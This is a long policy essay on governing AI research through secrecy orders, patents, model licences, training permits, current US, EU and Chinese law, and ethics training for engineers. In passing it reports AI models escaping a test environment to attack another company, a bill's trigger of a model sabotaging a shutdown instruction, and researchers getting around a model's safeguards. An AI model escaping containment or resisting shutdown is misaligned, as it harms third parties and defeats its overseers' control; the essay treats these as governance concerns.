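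The Atomic Energy Act bars patents on the most dangerous inventions, those useful only in atomic weapons. The 1954 version deals with secret nuclear information in a separate chapter. An AI law on the same model would vet people through permits, protect sensitive information through secrecy rules and use patent law only to remove obstacles.

### Secrecy orders

Secrecy orders are the one part of patent law designed directly for containment. Under the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the head of a government agency can decide that publishing an invention would harm national security. According to the Federal Register (2025), the Commissioner for Patents must then issue a secrecy order, and the patent office neither publishes the application nor grants a patent while the order is in force. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) adds that the inventor may not reveal the invention. Orders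 last for a year, but the government can renew them.

Their number has risen every year since 2020, as the figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show.

| Fiscal year | Orders in effect at year end | New orders | Orders withdrawn | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
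| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

The Navy and the Air Force sponsored 281 of the 356 new secrecy orders in 2024. The only figures for 2025 come from a video, *Your patent sucks*, which gives a total of 6,543 orders, with 18 new ones on private inventors. None of these counts separates AI from other subjects, so they do not show whether the government already uses secrecy orders on AI.

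The Federation of American Scientists (2013) suggested that orders against private inventors, meaning those who made their inventions without government support, might violate the constitutional right to free speech because they forbid speech before it happens. It noted that nobody seemed to have tested this in court. The issue would matter more in AI, where companies fund most of the leading research themselves.

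The UK patent office has a similar power under section 22 of the Patents Act 1977. It can prohibit an applicant from publishing information that might endanger national security or public safety, and breaking that prohibition is a crime. The public safety ground seems well suited to AI because it could cover, for example, a method that would help criminals make a poison, even if no foreign state or army had any interest in it.

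Secrecy orders prevent publication, but only if the inventor applies for a patent and has not already made the invention public. They cannot be combined with a patent licensing scheme, because no patent is granted while an order is in force.

### The Transformer patent

Google's patents on the Transformer are probably the best test of the proposal, because if licences could control a powerful AI technique, they would have mattered most for this one. The Transformer is a type of neural network in which each position in a text draws information from other positions, a process called attention. Google researchers described it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and the language models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude use designs based on it.

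Google filed its first patent application for the Transformer on 23 May 2017, and the paper appeared on 12 June. The government would have had about three weeks to spot the application, recognise its importance and impose secrecy. According to the Canadian record of a patent by Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues (2023), the application became public on 29 November 2018, more than 17 months after the paper had explained the method. OpenAI began to release GPT-2, which uses a Transformer, in February 2019, and Google received its first US patent on the design that October.

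Google's patents may cover models like GPT-2, which have the original Transformer's decoder (the part that writes the output) but not its encoder (the part that reads the input). Many people believe the first patent does not cover such models, and a commenter in the forum thread *How unusual is the fact that there is no AI monopoly* says this is why Google could not stop OpenAI. But the main claim in a second US patent, *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* by Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues (2020), requires a decoder with attention and does not mention an encoder. Google also has a patent on models without an encoder, *Attention-based decoder-only sequence transduction neural networks* by Shazeer, Kaiser and colleagues (2024). A court might still read the claims narrowly or strike them down.

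Google does not appear to have sued anyone over these patents, and we can only guess why. It may doubt that they would survive in court. It may also fear retaliation from other technology companies, which have large patent portfolios of their own. In *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, Google's head of patent policy told the US Senate that the company owned more than 62,000 patents worldwide (Sheridan, 2023). Companies with portfolios this large often tolerate one another's infringements or exchange licences.

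If a law had obliged Google to attach safety conditions to every Transformer licence from 2020 onwards, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta would have needed licences, but Google would not. Many people doing harmless work would also have needed them, because the patent lists translation, speech recognition, summaries, medical diagnosis and image descriptions among the possible uses. The patent describes a network's structure, which is much the same whether the model is small and harmless or large and dangerous. Somebody would still have had to decide which uses needed strict conditions, and that is the hard part of any permit scheme.

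The US patents that stem from Google's 2018 application should expire in May 2038 if Google keeps paying the fees. The licence conditions would then end, even if Transformers had become more dangerous.

The scheme's one real strength would have been that only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, and they are easy to find and have plenty of money to lose in court. But that would make them equally easy to regulate with permits, which would also bind Google.

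### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that patents require publication, so applying to patent a method that would otherwise stay secret makes it harder to contain. Supporters can reply that AI researchers usually publish their methods anyway, as the Transformer's inventors did, but that reply is getting weaker. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Google now holds back strategically important AI papers for six months, and that one researcher could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper today.

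Compulsory safety conditions would also make patents less attractive. Companies that disliked the conditions could stop filing patent applications and rely on trade secrets, which TRIPS obliges countries to protect. WIPO thinks OpenAI relies mainly on secrecy and speed. Secrecy might keep a dangerous method away from outsiders, but it would also hide it from those running the licensing scheme.

Patents also apply only where they are granted. Only about 9% of the generative AI patent families (groups of filings on the same invention) published in 2025 had appeared in two or more jurisdictions. People outside the jurisdiction where one of the others was filed can read it and use its methods freely. The share is low partly because Chinese inventors, who file most of these patents, usually file only in China. It may rise, since applicants often file at home first and abroad later. A supporter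 might fairly reply that patents in a handful of countries would cover most of the companies now able to train the largest models, but a patent scheme would give those companies a reason to move some of their work elsewhere.

Research exemptions also vary by country. Britain and many other European countries let people experiment on a patented invention to learn more about it. American courts allow almost none of this, and in 2002 a federal appeals court held that even a university's research can fall outside the exemption if it furthers the university's business. European exemptions generally cover research on an invention but not research that merely uses it as a tool, so training a commercial chatbot would probably not qualify. But a laboratory studying how to make a dangerous technique more powerful might well qualify, even though a safety scheme would be meant to control that kind of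 work.

Many AI methods cannot be patented. The US Supreme Court held in *Alice* (2014) that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable. A federal appeals court held in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025) that applying standard machine learning in a new setting is not enough either. The boundary remains unclear. *This software engineer is taking Google to the U.S. Supreme Court* (Kaste, 2026) describes an inventor who wants the Court to clarify *Alice* after judges invalidated his software patent without examining the source code he had submitted. Much of AI's recent progress has come from training bigger models on more data, an idea that is almost certainly too abstract to patent.

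Even valid patents seldom stop others from using an invention. Bloomberg Government's *The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn't Started* (2026) counts more than 32,000 US patents granted in 2025 in the main class for machine learning, but only 53 lawsuits filed that year over patents in that class. In most cases with an outcome, the parties settled, the owner dropped the case or the defendant showed that the patent was invalid.

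More lawsuits are coming. *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation* (Quinn, 2026) reports a suit over five patents, and Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* reports one by a Texas company. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology has filed three suits against Microsoft and Amazon since May 2026, and lawyers quoted in *Should we expect a wave of AI patent cases?* (Robert, 2026) compare the trend to the litigation that followed the internet boom. But patent owners usually bring such cases for money, so a wave of them could make AI more expensive without making it safer.

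Any authority that wanted to check AI patents would struggle with the number of them. Patent offices published more than 435,000 families of AI patents in 2025. Generative AI accounted for 37,808 of them, twice as many as in 2024 and about 100 a day. An authority could manage the work only if the law limited its checks to a short list of techniques. The list would also have to include unpatented techniques, or it would miss much of the danger.

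Finally, terrorists and criminals will not apply for a licence. Every law has this weakness, and the usual reply is that controls on suppliers can still keep dangerous things away from people who ignore the law. Patent conditions could help by requiring licensed companies to guard their model weights. But patent infringement is normally a civil matter, and the threat of damages does little to deter someone who has no money or whom the patent owner cannot identify. A permit law can at least impose criminal penalties.

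### Buying patents to slow research

Some people want to use patents to block dangerous work outright. *Patent Trolling to Save the World* proposes a nonprofit that would buy patents on harmful but profitable inventions and sue anyone who used them, though its author admits to knowing very little about patent law. Altruistic inventors might sell their patents at a discount. The author's example is FlashAttention, a way of running Transformers faster on the same chips. If an activist had patented it and refused all licences, AI would have been slower and less profitable, and fewer people might have worked on it.

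Unlike a company such as Google, the nonprofit would make no products, so the companies it sued could not retaliate with patents of their own. But it might not be able to make them stop using the invention. Since a 2006 Supreme Court ruling, a patent owner who wants a US court to order an infringer to stop has had to show, among other things, that money would not be adequate compensation. This is difficult for an owner that does not use the invention, so the nonprofit might win only a royalty. The royalty would act like a tax on the technique, which the richest AI companies could easily afford.

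Buying patents from large companies could also fail if the sellers belong to the LOT Network. Google's *Patent Programs* describes this as an agreement, launched in 2014 by Google, Canon, Red Hat and others, that protects members from lawsuits over one another's patents if those patents pass to a firm that makes its money by suing. If the nonprofit counted as such a firm, every member would already have a licence to any patent the nonprofit bought from another member.

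One commenter on the proposal thought the nonprofit would need hundreds of millions of dollars before AI companies took notice. The commenter also pointed out that companies defend themselves against patent suits by building their own patent portfolios, so the threat of lawsuits might lead AI companies to patent, and therefore publish, methods they now keep secret. This persuaded the author that the strategy would not work against the risks from AI, though it might still work in other fields, such as factory farming.

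Patenting a dangerous technique can also give people in some countries earlier access to it while delaying access in others. Suppose an activist invents a technique five years before anyone else would have and applies for a patent at once. The application becomes public after 18 months, so people in countries where the activist has no patent get the technique three and a half years early. People in countries with a patent may have to wait until year 20, 15 years longer than otherwise, but only if the activist can afford to sue and the courts order infringers to stop.

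Another commenter suggested patenting many ideas without developing any of them, to avoid advancing the field. But a patent has to publicly disclose how to carry out the invention, and an application that is too vague to do so may be invalid.

### Licences on the models themselves

AI developers can also attach conditions to a finished model. The best-known examples are Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which let people download and modify a model but forbid specific harmful uses, such as exploiting children or spreading false information to hurt someone. Anyone who shares the model or a modified version must apply the same restrictions. The language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion both came out under such licences in 2022.

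These licences rely mainly on copyright and contract, and they avoid some of the problems with patents. The developer does not have to publish how it trained the model, and copyright applies in most countries without registration. But it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights, because a computer produces them automatically during training, and a contract binds only people who agreed to it. Unlike a patent, neither copyright nor contract stops someone from building a similar model independently.

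Apparently no court has yet ruled on a breach of the use restrictions in a RAIL licence. A well-known breach of similar terms involved Llama, a language model that Meta lets people download if they agree not to use it for military purposes. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some at institutions linked to the army, had used an early version of Llama to build a tool for military intelligence. Meta said it had not authorised this, but it could not withdraw the copies people had downloaded. Once a company has released a model's weights, it can only complain or sue when someone breaks its terms, and it cannot close the user's account as it could if the model ran only on its own servers.

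## Requiring permits for laboratories and training runs

Meta could not recall Llama because the copies were already on other people's computers. A research permit would let the state step in before anyone trains a model, or at least before anyone outside the company can download it. It would also shift the burden of proof from officials to the applicant, who would have to show that the work was safe enough.

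### How a permit would work

Suppose the law requires a permit for any training run that uses more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a company plans a run three times that size. Before it starts, the company describes the model, the training data, how it will protect the weights, the dangerous abilities it expects and the tests it will do during training. Officials approve the run, refuse it or attach conditions, such as a pause for testing halfway through. They can suspend the permit if a test goes badly or the company breaks a condition. The permit ends with the run, whereas a permit for a whole laboratory would need renewal every few years.

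Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point to three American regulators that already regulate in stages. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and, separately, its manufacture. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug from the laboratory through human trials to monitoring after it goes on sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires both a permit to build a reactor and a licence to operate it. The nuclear approach may suit AI best, because a model can do damage inside the company that built it, before it has any customers.

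Computing power is the easiest trigger for a permit to apply, since a company knows roughly how much it will need before training begins. An H100, a common AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training. A run of 10^26 operations would therefore occupy about 32,000 of these chips for 90 days, which is hard to hide. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

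A permit trigger based on a model's capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, is more closely tied to the danger. But nobody can test a model before it is trained, so this trigger suits releases better than training runs.

The law could also list types of research that need a permit. One candidate is decentralised training. Scher (2026) suggests in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that an international agreement might ban work on it, because it would make countries' compliance harder to check. A list could cover dangerous ideas that need few chips, but AI has no agreed counterpart to biology's seven experiments of concern, so somebody would have to write one.

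Proposals for AI "licences" often leave unclear what the state would be approving. There are at least four possibilities.

| Permit for | Who applies | What officials examine | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An organisation | Laboratory or company | Security, management, safety record | A reckless project inside an approved laboratory |
| A training run | Company training the model | Size of the run, planned tests, protection of weights | Small experiments that lead to better methods |
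| A release | Company offering or publishing the model | Test results and safeguards | Thefts and accidents before release |
| An individual researcher | Scientist or engineer | Qualifications, training, perhaps background | Mistakes by competent, well-meaning people |

An accident in July 2026 showed why a release permit may come too late. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when they broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), one of the models involved had not yet been released. A permit for the organisation or the training run could have set conditions for the test, but it would have helped only if an official had asked how well the test environment could contain the models.

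Permits for individuals could be practical because relatively few people would need them. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI, while the United States licenses around a million doctors. An individual permit could require ethics training, and someone who lost it for misconduct could not simply move to another company. But examining applicants would be harder than in medicine, because AI safety has a much less established body of knowledge to test them on.

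### From review boards to licensing bills

In a 2013 essay, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed review boards for AI research, like those that approve medical experiments. Experts on the boards would separate proposals for narrow systems from those that might lead to AI with general, human-level ability.

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems and be able to revoke the licences. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework under which an independent body would license companies developing advanced general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, put safety standards, registration and reporting first, and treated licensing as only one possible way to enforce them.

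None of this became law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies only to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

### The law in December 2026

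The United States still does not generally require a permit to train or release an AI model. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary reviews of advanced models and, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing before release.

Later that month the government imposed something close to it. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, the Commerce Department required export licences for that model and Mythos 5. The restriction covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. The department lifted the controls before the end of June. Officials had in effect used a power designed for exports to withdraw two commercial products, without the published criteria that a proper permit scheme would need.

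Three proposals in Congress would give the government clearer powers. The most ambitious is a Senate draft that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarises a Reuters report, developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. Senators were also debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026).

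The senators had published no text by mid-September. Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and Cruz said that a committee could not take up the bill until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Democrats are set to control both chambers from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

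Unlike a research permit, this draft would regulate only the release of models, and it would allow a release unless the government objected. A company could still train whatever it liked.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply at a later stage still. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, and PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists it as in committee. Large AI companies would have to be able to stop their models and cut off users, and would have to report incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after an incident, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, or unintended behaviour that killed at least ten people or did $100 million of damage. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and defying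 an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

The bill might not have covered the accident that drew attention to it. It applies to technology that a company makes available to others, and one of the OpenAI models involved had not been released. It also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were being tested when they escaped. However, a court might decide that the exclusion stopped applying once they left the controlled environment.

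A third proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would apply at an earlier stage of research. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, internal use or release after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, whereas a permit scheme would require the company to justify its research. The bill would license only the independent auditors who assess the largest developers.

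| Measure | Status | Stage it covers | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | Talks stalled in September 2026 | Release | Block a model it judges unsafe |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In House committee | After an incident | Order a company to limit or shut down a model |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | Development, internal use and release | Suspend work for a limited time if catastrophe is imminent |
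| California's SB 53 | In force | Mainly release | Require reports and fine companies |
| EU AI Act | In force, with some duties postponed | Development and release | Demand information, require changes, restrict or recall a model |
| China's filing rules | In force | Launch of a public service | Stop a service from opening until it passes an assessment |

State and European laws rely mostly on disclosure. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, California requires developers to publish a report before they release a powerful new model, and to notify the state of serious safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. Nearly all the American and international frameworks compared in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also require companies to protect model weights.

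The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer then has to test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but does not have to wait for approval. Models developed solely for scientific research are exempt.

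China comes closest to requiring permission. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities, so in practice officials review the service before it opens. But the rules do not apply to research or to systems used only inside a company. Much of the assessment is about content the state wants to suppress, which illustrates the worry that a licensing body will use its discretion against ideas it dislikes.

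### Encryption and the limits on controlling code

The United States has tried to control code with permits before. For much of the 1990s it classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. Phil Zimmermann's PGP, a program that let ordinary people encrypt their email, appeared in 1991 and soon spread abroad anyway. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years before dropping the case. Printed books were exempt from the controls, so PGP's supporters published the source code as a book, took it abroad and scanned it.

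The controls failed to contain strong encryption, but they had more effect on companies that obeyed them. American firms sold foreigners weakened products, including web browsers with encryption keys short enough for hobbyists to break. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but many websites continued to support the weak settings. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could exploit these settings to break into supposedly secure connections.

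It also led to the main court case on whether code is speech. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish the code and a paper about it. He argued that the licence requirement stopped him from teaching Snuffle or discussing it at conferences. A federal district court ruled for him in 1996, and so did an appeals panel in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew its ruling to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the court could decide. Mark and Scher stress that *Bernstein* is therefore not a binding precedent, and that later courts have looked at how far software is functional and how far it expresses ideas.

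Much like Snuffle, the code that trains an AI model is fairly short, and experts read it to learn from it. The model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read that way. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers AI algorithms but not weights.

They think permits for training and release would probably be legal even if a court did treat them as restrictions on speech. American courts sometimes accept a system of prior approval if it has clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal. Congress would have to create the system, because courts are unlikely to let an agency claim so much power under an old law.

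Mark and Scher also examine a scheme in which the government could classify AI research, as it does nuclear research, and punish anyone who published it. Courts would presume this unconstitutional, and the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. That test comes from the government's failed attempt to stop newspapers printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971. In 1979 the government won a temporary order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case when similar information appeared elsewhere.

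A permit scheme is less vulnerable to legal challenge if it controls what researchers run on their chips but not what they publish. This leaves a large gap, because a published method can help unlicensed developers as much as licensed ones.

### Objections and replies

Many critics suspect that licensing would protect the companies that already lead the field. Large companies can easily pay for lawyers and safety tests, and they may help write the rules. The regulator could then come to serve the industry it oversees, which economists call regulatory capture. Altman asked for licensing in 2023, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed letting the government block unsafe models, according to Leodex's *Anthropic CEO Amodei proposes government authority to block risky AI models*. This fits the critics' suspicion, but a company may support a rule because it is good, and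 these rules would restrict Altman's and Amodei's own products.

Thresholds can spare newcomers much of the cost. The FRONTIER Act reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Regulatory capture could still happen through the auditors, since each of these developers would hire its own. The bill requires auditors to be independent of the industry and asks a congressional watchdog to report on this every year. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the government to do the assessments itself until a healthy market in private auditors exists. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other groups also asked that the government, not the companies, set the safety standards.

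Academics worry that permits would end open research. A threshold of 10^26 operations would affect very few of them, because hardly any university could afford 32,000 H100s. The problem is more serious for developers who publish their weights. Nobody can recall published weights, so a cautious official would have good reason to refuse a permit. Exempting academic work, as the Kill Switch Act does, avoids this but leaves some dangerous models unregulated.

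Regulators may also be too slow. Mark and Scher consider the time that American agencies take to make rules the largest legal obstacle to AI permits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a similar point about a proposed federal framework in which a government centre would test each model before release. The centre could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the tests ran past a deadline, so the requirement would be effective only if the centre had enough staff to finish on time. A permit scheme also needs a rule for when officials miss a deadline. Automatic approval rewards companies for overwhelming officials with paperwork, while automatic refusal can leave billions of dollars' worth of chips idle. Hiring enough officials seems more promising than either, since there are only about five leading American laboratories to oversee.

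Strict rules in one country could drive research to another. American encryption companies complained that export controls were losing them sales to foreign rivals. A US training permit would not bind DeepSeek in China. But data centres are harder to move than encryption software, and AI companies that moved would still want American customers. A release permit could apply to every model sold in the United States, wherever it was trained. That would remove much of the reason to leave, although it would not affect foreign laboratories that had no interest in selling there.

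Nobody has a reliable way to measure how dangerous a model is. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, Anthropic disputed that the flagged technique was dangerous and said rival models could do the same. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* observes that there was no neutral way to settle the dispute. The FRONTIER Act would have auditors judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. To do so, they would have to estimate the unknown probability and the severity of a harm that has never happened.

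Computing thresholds avoid such guesses but go out of date as better methods let smaller runs produce equally capable models. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), officials would review the threshold at least every two years, but they could only raise it. If a model trained with 10^25 operations were as dangerous as today's largest ones, officials would need a new law to cover it.

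Some people would therefore rather change companies' incentives. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues for doing so without licensing, alongside tight control of advanced chips and model weights. One such incentive is legal liability, which gives companies a reason to be careful by making them pay for the harm they cause, without requiring officials to predict which models will cause it. But liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and a pandemic could cost far more than any AI company is worth. Permits make the most sense for harms too large for a company to pay for, and liability for smaller ones.

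### Detecting unlicensed research

A permit requirement does little if people can ignore it unnoticed. Scher lists 28 ways governments could verify compliance with an international ban on certain AI research. Most would also work for a national permit scheme.

Known companies are the easiest to watch. Inspectors could work inside them full-time, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI systems could search a company's code for forbidden experiments and report only violations, which would protect trade secrets. Five or more employees from different divisions could periodically sign a statement that the company was running no forbidden experiments, so a cover-up would require all of them to lie.

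Secret projects are harder to find. Scher suggests rewarding whistleblowers, as a US financial regulator does. The regulator pays them 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Intelligence agencies could also look for unusual hiring or chip rentals, though AI research leaves fewer physical traces than a weapons programme.

Small experiments may leave no trace that an inspector could find. Scher cites an analysis of the improved methods behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed around half of these methods with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips, or about 10^21 operations in total. That is a hundred-thousandth of the 10^26 threshold, and eight H100s could perform that many operations in about four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small in the world.

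However, many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, and some of the most important advances show their full benefit only at scale. A secret group might invent a better method on eight chips but would need many more to confirm that it works and to build a powerful model with it. A permit requirement for large training runs could stop the group at that point, even if nobody had noticed the earlier research.

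Scher guesses that criminalizing frontier research would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. A permit scheme would probably deter fewer people than a ban. Licensed laboratories would still train experts and buy chips, and unlicensed work is easier to conceal among similar legal work.

Inspectors can monitor an AI system that does research far more closely than they could ethically monitor a human scientist, and with fewer legal objections. But anyone with the weights can copy such a system, and a small one may run on a home computer, where no permit office would know to look.

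## Whether ethics training changes what engineers do

A colleague may hear about a dangerous experiment that a permit office would miss, and one purpose of ethics training is to make that colleague more likely to object. Training is also easier to test than a permit scheme, because a university can train one group of students and compare them with an untrained group.

### Four aims

Suppose an engineer is testing a model a week before its release and finds that it gives unusually good advice on growing a dangerous virus. To respond well, she has to know the company's rules on such results, recognize that they apply here, work out what should happen next, and tell somebody, even though her manager has promised customers the model by Friday. An ethics course could help with the first three steps and still achieve nothing if she doesn't tell anyone.

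In *Evidence Review of Business Ethics Interventions*, Gulseren and Turner (2019) use the psychologist James Rest's division of moral development into sensitivity, judgement, motivation and character. They say that short sessions can teach people to spot and analyse a moral problem but may not change how they behave. Changing motivation or character takes longer, and fewer courses attempt it.

| Aim | What an AI course might teach | Usual test | What a good score leaves open |
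|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the rules | Company policy, reporting laws, whom to tell | Quiz | Whether people follow a rule that costs their employer money |
| Noticing a risk | Past cases and their warning signs | Self-rating, or a story with a hidden problem | Whether they would notice it at work, in a hurry and without a prompt |
| Reasoning about it | Forecasting harm and weighing it against benefits | Answers to dilemmas | Whether they would reach the same conclusion with a bonus at stake |
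| Acting on it | Practice in objecting, refusing and reporting | Stated intentions or, rarely, records of behaviour | Whether they would do the same when it could cost them their job |

### What a compulsory course could contain

A course for AI engineers could last about eight hours. The first hour would cover rules such as the company's safety policy and the deadlines for reporting incidents to the state. The rest could use real cases, including OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, the military tool that Chinese researchers built from Llama, and the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026. For each case, participants would see only what the engineers knew beforehand and say what they would check. They could then practise telling a manager, played by another participant, that a release should wait.

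The simplest way to enforce the training requirement is to tie it to something engineers need, such as an individual research permit or an account on the company's computing cluster. Universities could require the course for a degree, and funders could require it for a grant. A regulator could inspect companies' training records and fine them for gaps. Those records would mostly show who attended, so to test whether staff notice and report dangers, a company could plant an alarming result in a routine evaluation and see who reports it, much as employers send out fake phishing emails. But staff might later mistake a real alarm for a drill.

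Requiring 10,000 engineers to take an eight-hour course would cost $40 million at $500 an hour per engineer, which the leading companies could easily afford. The figure of 10,000 fits Scher's estimate of how many people can advance the most capable AI.

### Reading a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, publishes a code of ethics to guide decisions in computing. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested its effect in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories about dilemmas at work, over matters such as collecting users' data or taking an employer's data home, and asked what they would do. About half of the participants saw a short version of the code, with a link to the full text. The others read only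 that their fictional employer had strong ethical standards.

Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals responded to any of the stories. One story resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code said they would write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not.

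However, a study of this size could easily miss a real effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, the code would probably have had to change the answers of at least a quarter of them for the study to detect an effect reliably. The experiment also compared the code with a general appeal to ethics, rather than with nothing, and a few minutes with a document is much less training than a course provides. The result is mainly evidence against the most minimal training, in which staff read a policy and click to confirm they have read it.

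Another finding is more encouraging for teaching through cases. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story said they would write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Knowing about the scandal may have made them less willing to write it, or students who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

All of these answers are statements of intention. Refusing in a questionnaire has no consequences for the respondent, so the same people may refuse less often at work.

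### Averages across many courses

Researchers usually report a course's benefit as an effect size called Cohen's *d*. This is the difference between two average scores, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. If *d* is 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person scores higher than about 69% of untrained people.

In one of several meta-analyses that Gulseren and Turner summarise, Antes and colleagues (2009) combined the results of 26 evaluations of ethics courses for scientists and found a modest overall benefit. The average effect was 0.61 in studies whose authors had taught the course and 0.29 in the others. Researchers who teach ethics may be unusually good at it, but they also have a reason to want their own course to look successful.

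Watts and colleagues (2017) covered 66 studies with about 10,000 participants. According to Gulseren and Turner, voluntary courses had an average effect of 0.52 and compulsory ones 0.26. This means the average participant outscored about 70% of untrained people after a voluntary course, but only about 60% after a compulsory one. Keen students are more likely to volunteer, so compulsion itself may not make a course worse. But a law requiring training would also have to reach reluctant people, so the lower figure is the better guide to what it would achieve.

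The evidence on business students and managers is mixed. *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* (2009) found minimal effects on perceptions, behaviour and awareness. In a later meta-analysis of 83 studies, Medeiros and colleagues (2017) found an average effect of 0.46 on behavioural measures and 0.16 on attitudes. The behavioural measures include tests of moral reasoning and decision-making, so the 0.46 does not measure conduct alone. On these measures, courses of four to nine hours had larger effects than courses of 45 hours or more (0.80 against 0.32), and working professionals gained more than undergraduates (1.11 against 0.37). Some of these averages may rest on few studies, but they give some support to a short course for working engineers.

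Very little research on ethics training measures what people do afterwards. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, point out that Watts and colleagues did not try to use behaviour as a measure of success, because almost all the studies they reviewed had tested reasoning, attitudes or knowledge. A scientist could do well on any of those tests and still fabricate data.

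### What students bought for lunch

An earlier review by Schwitzgebel, *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, found only four relevant sets of behavioural data, two on honesty in the laboratory and two on donations to student charities. The data suggested no overall effect but were too limited to settle the question.

The 2020 study was much larger, with 1,332 students in four philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. Some read an article arguing that it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat and discussed it for 50 minutes. The rest did the same with an article on giving to charity. Without the students' knowledge, the researchers then looked at 13,642 receipts from 495 students who had bought food on campus with their student cards.

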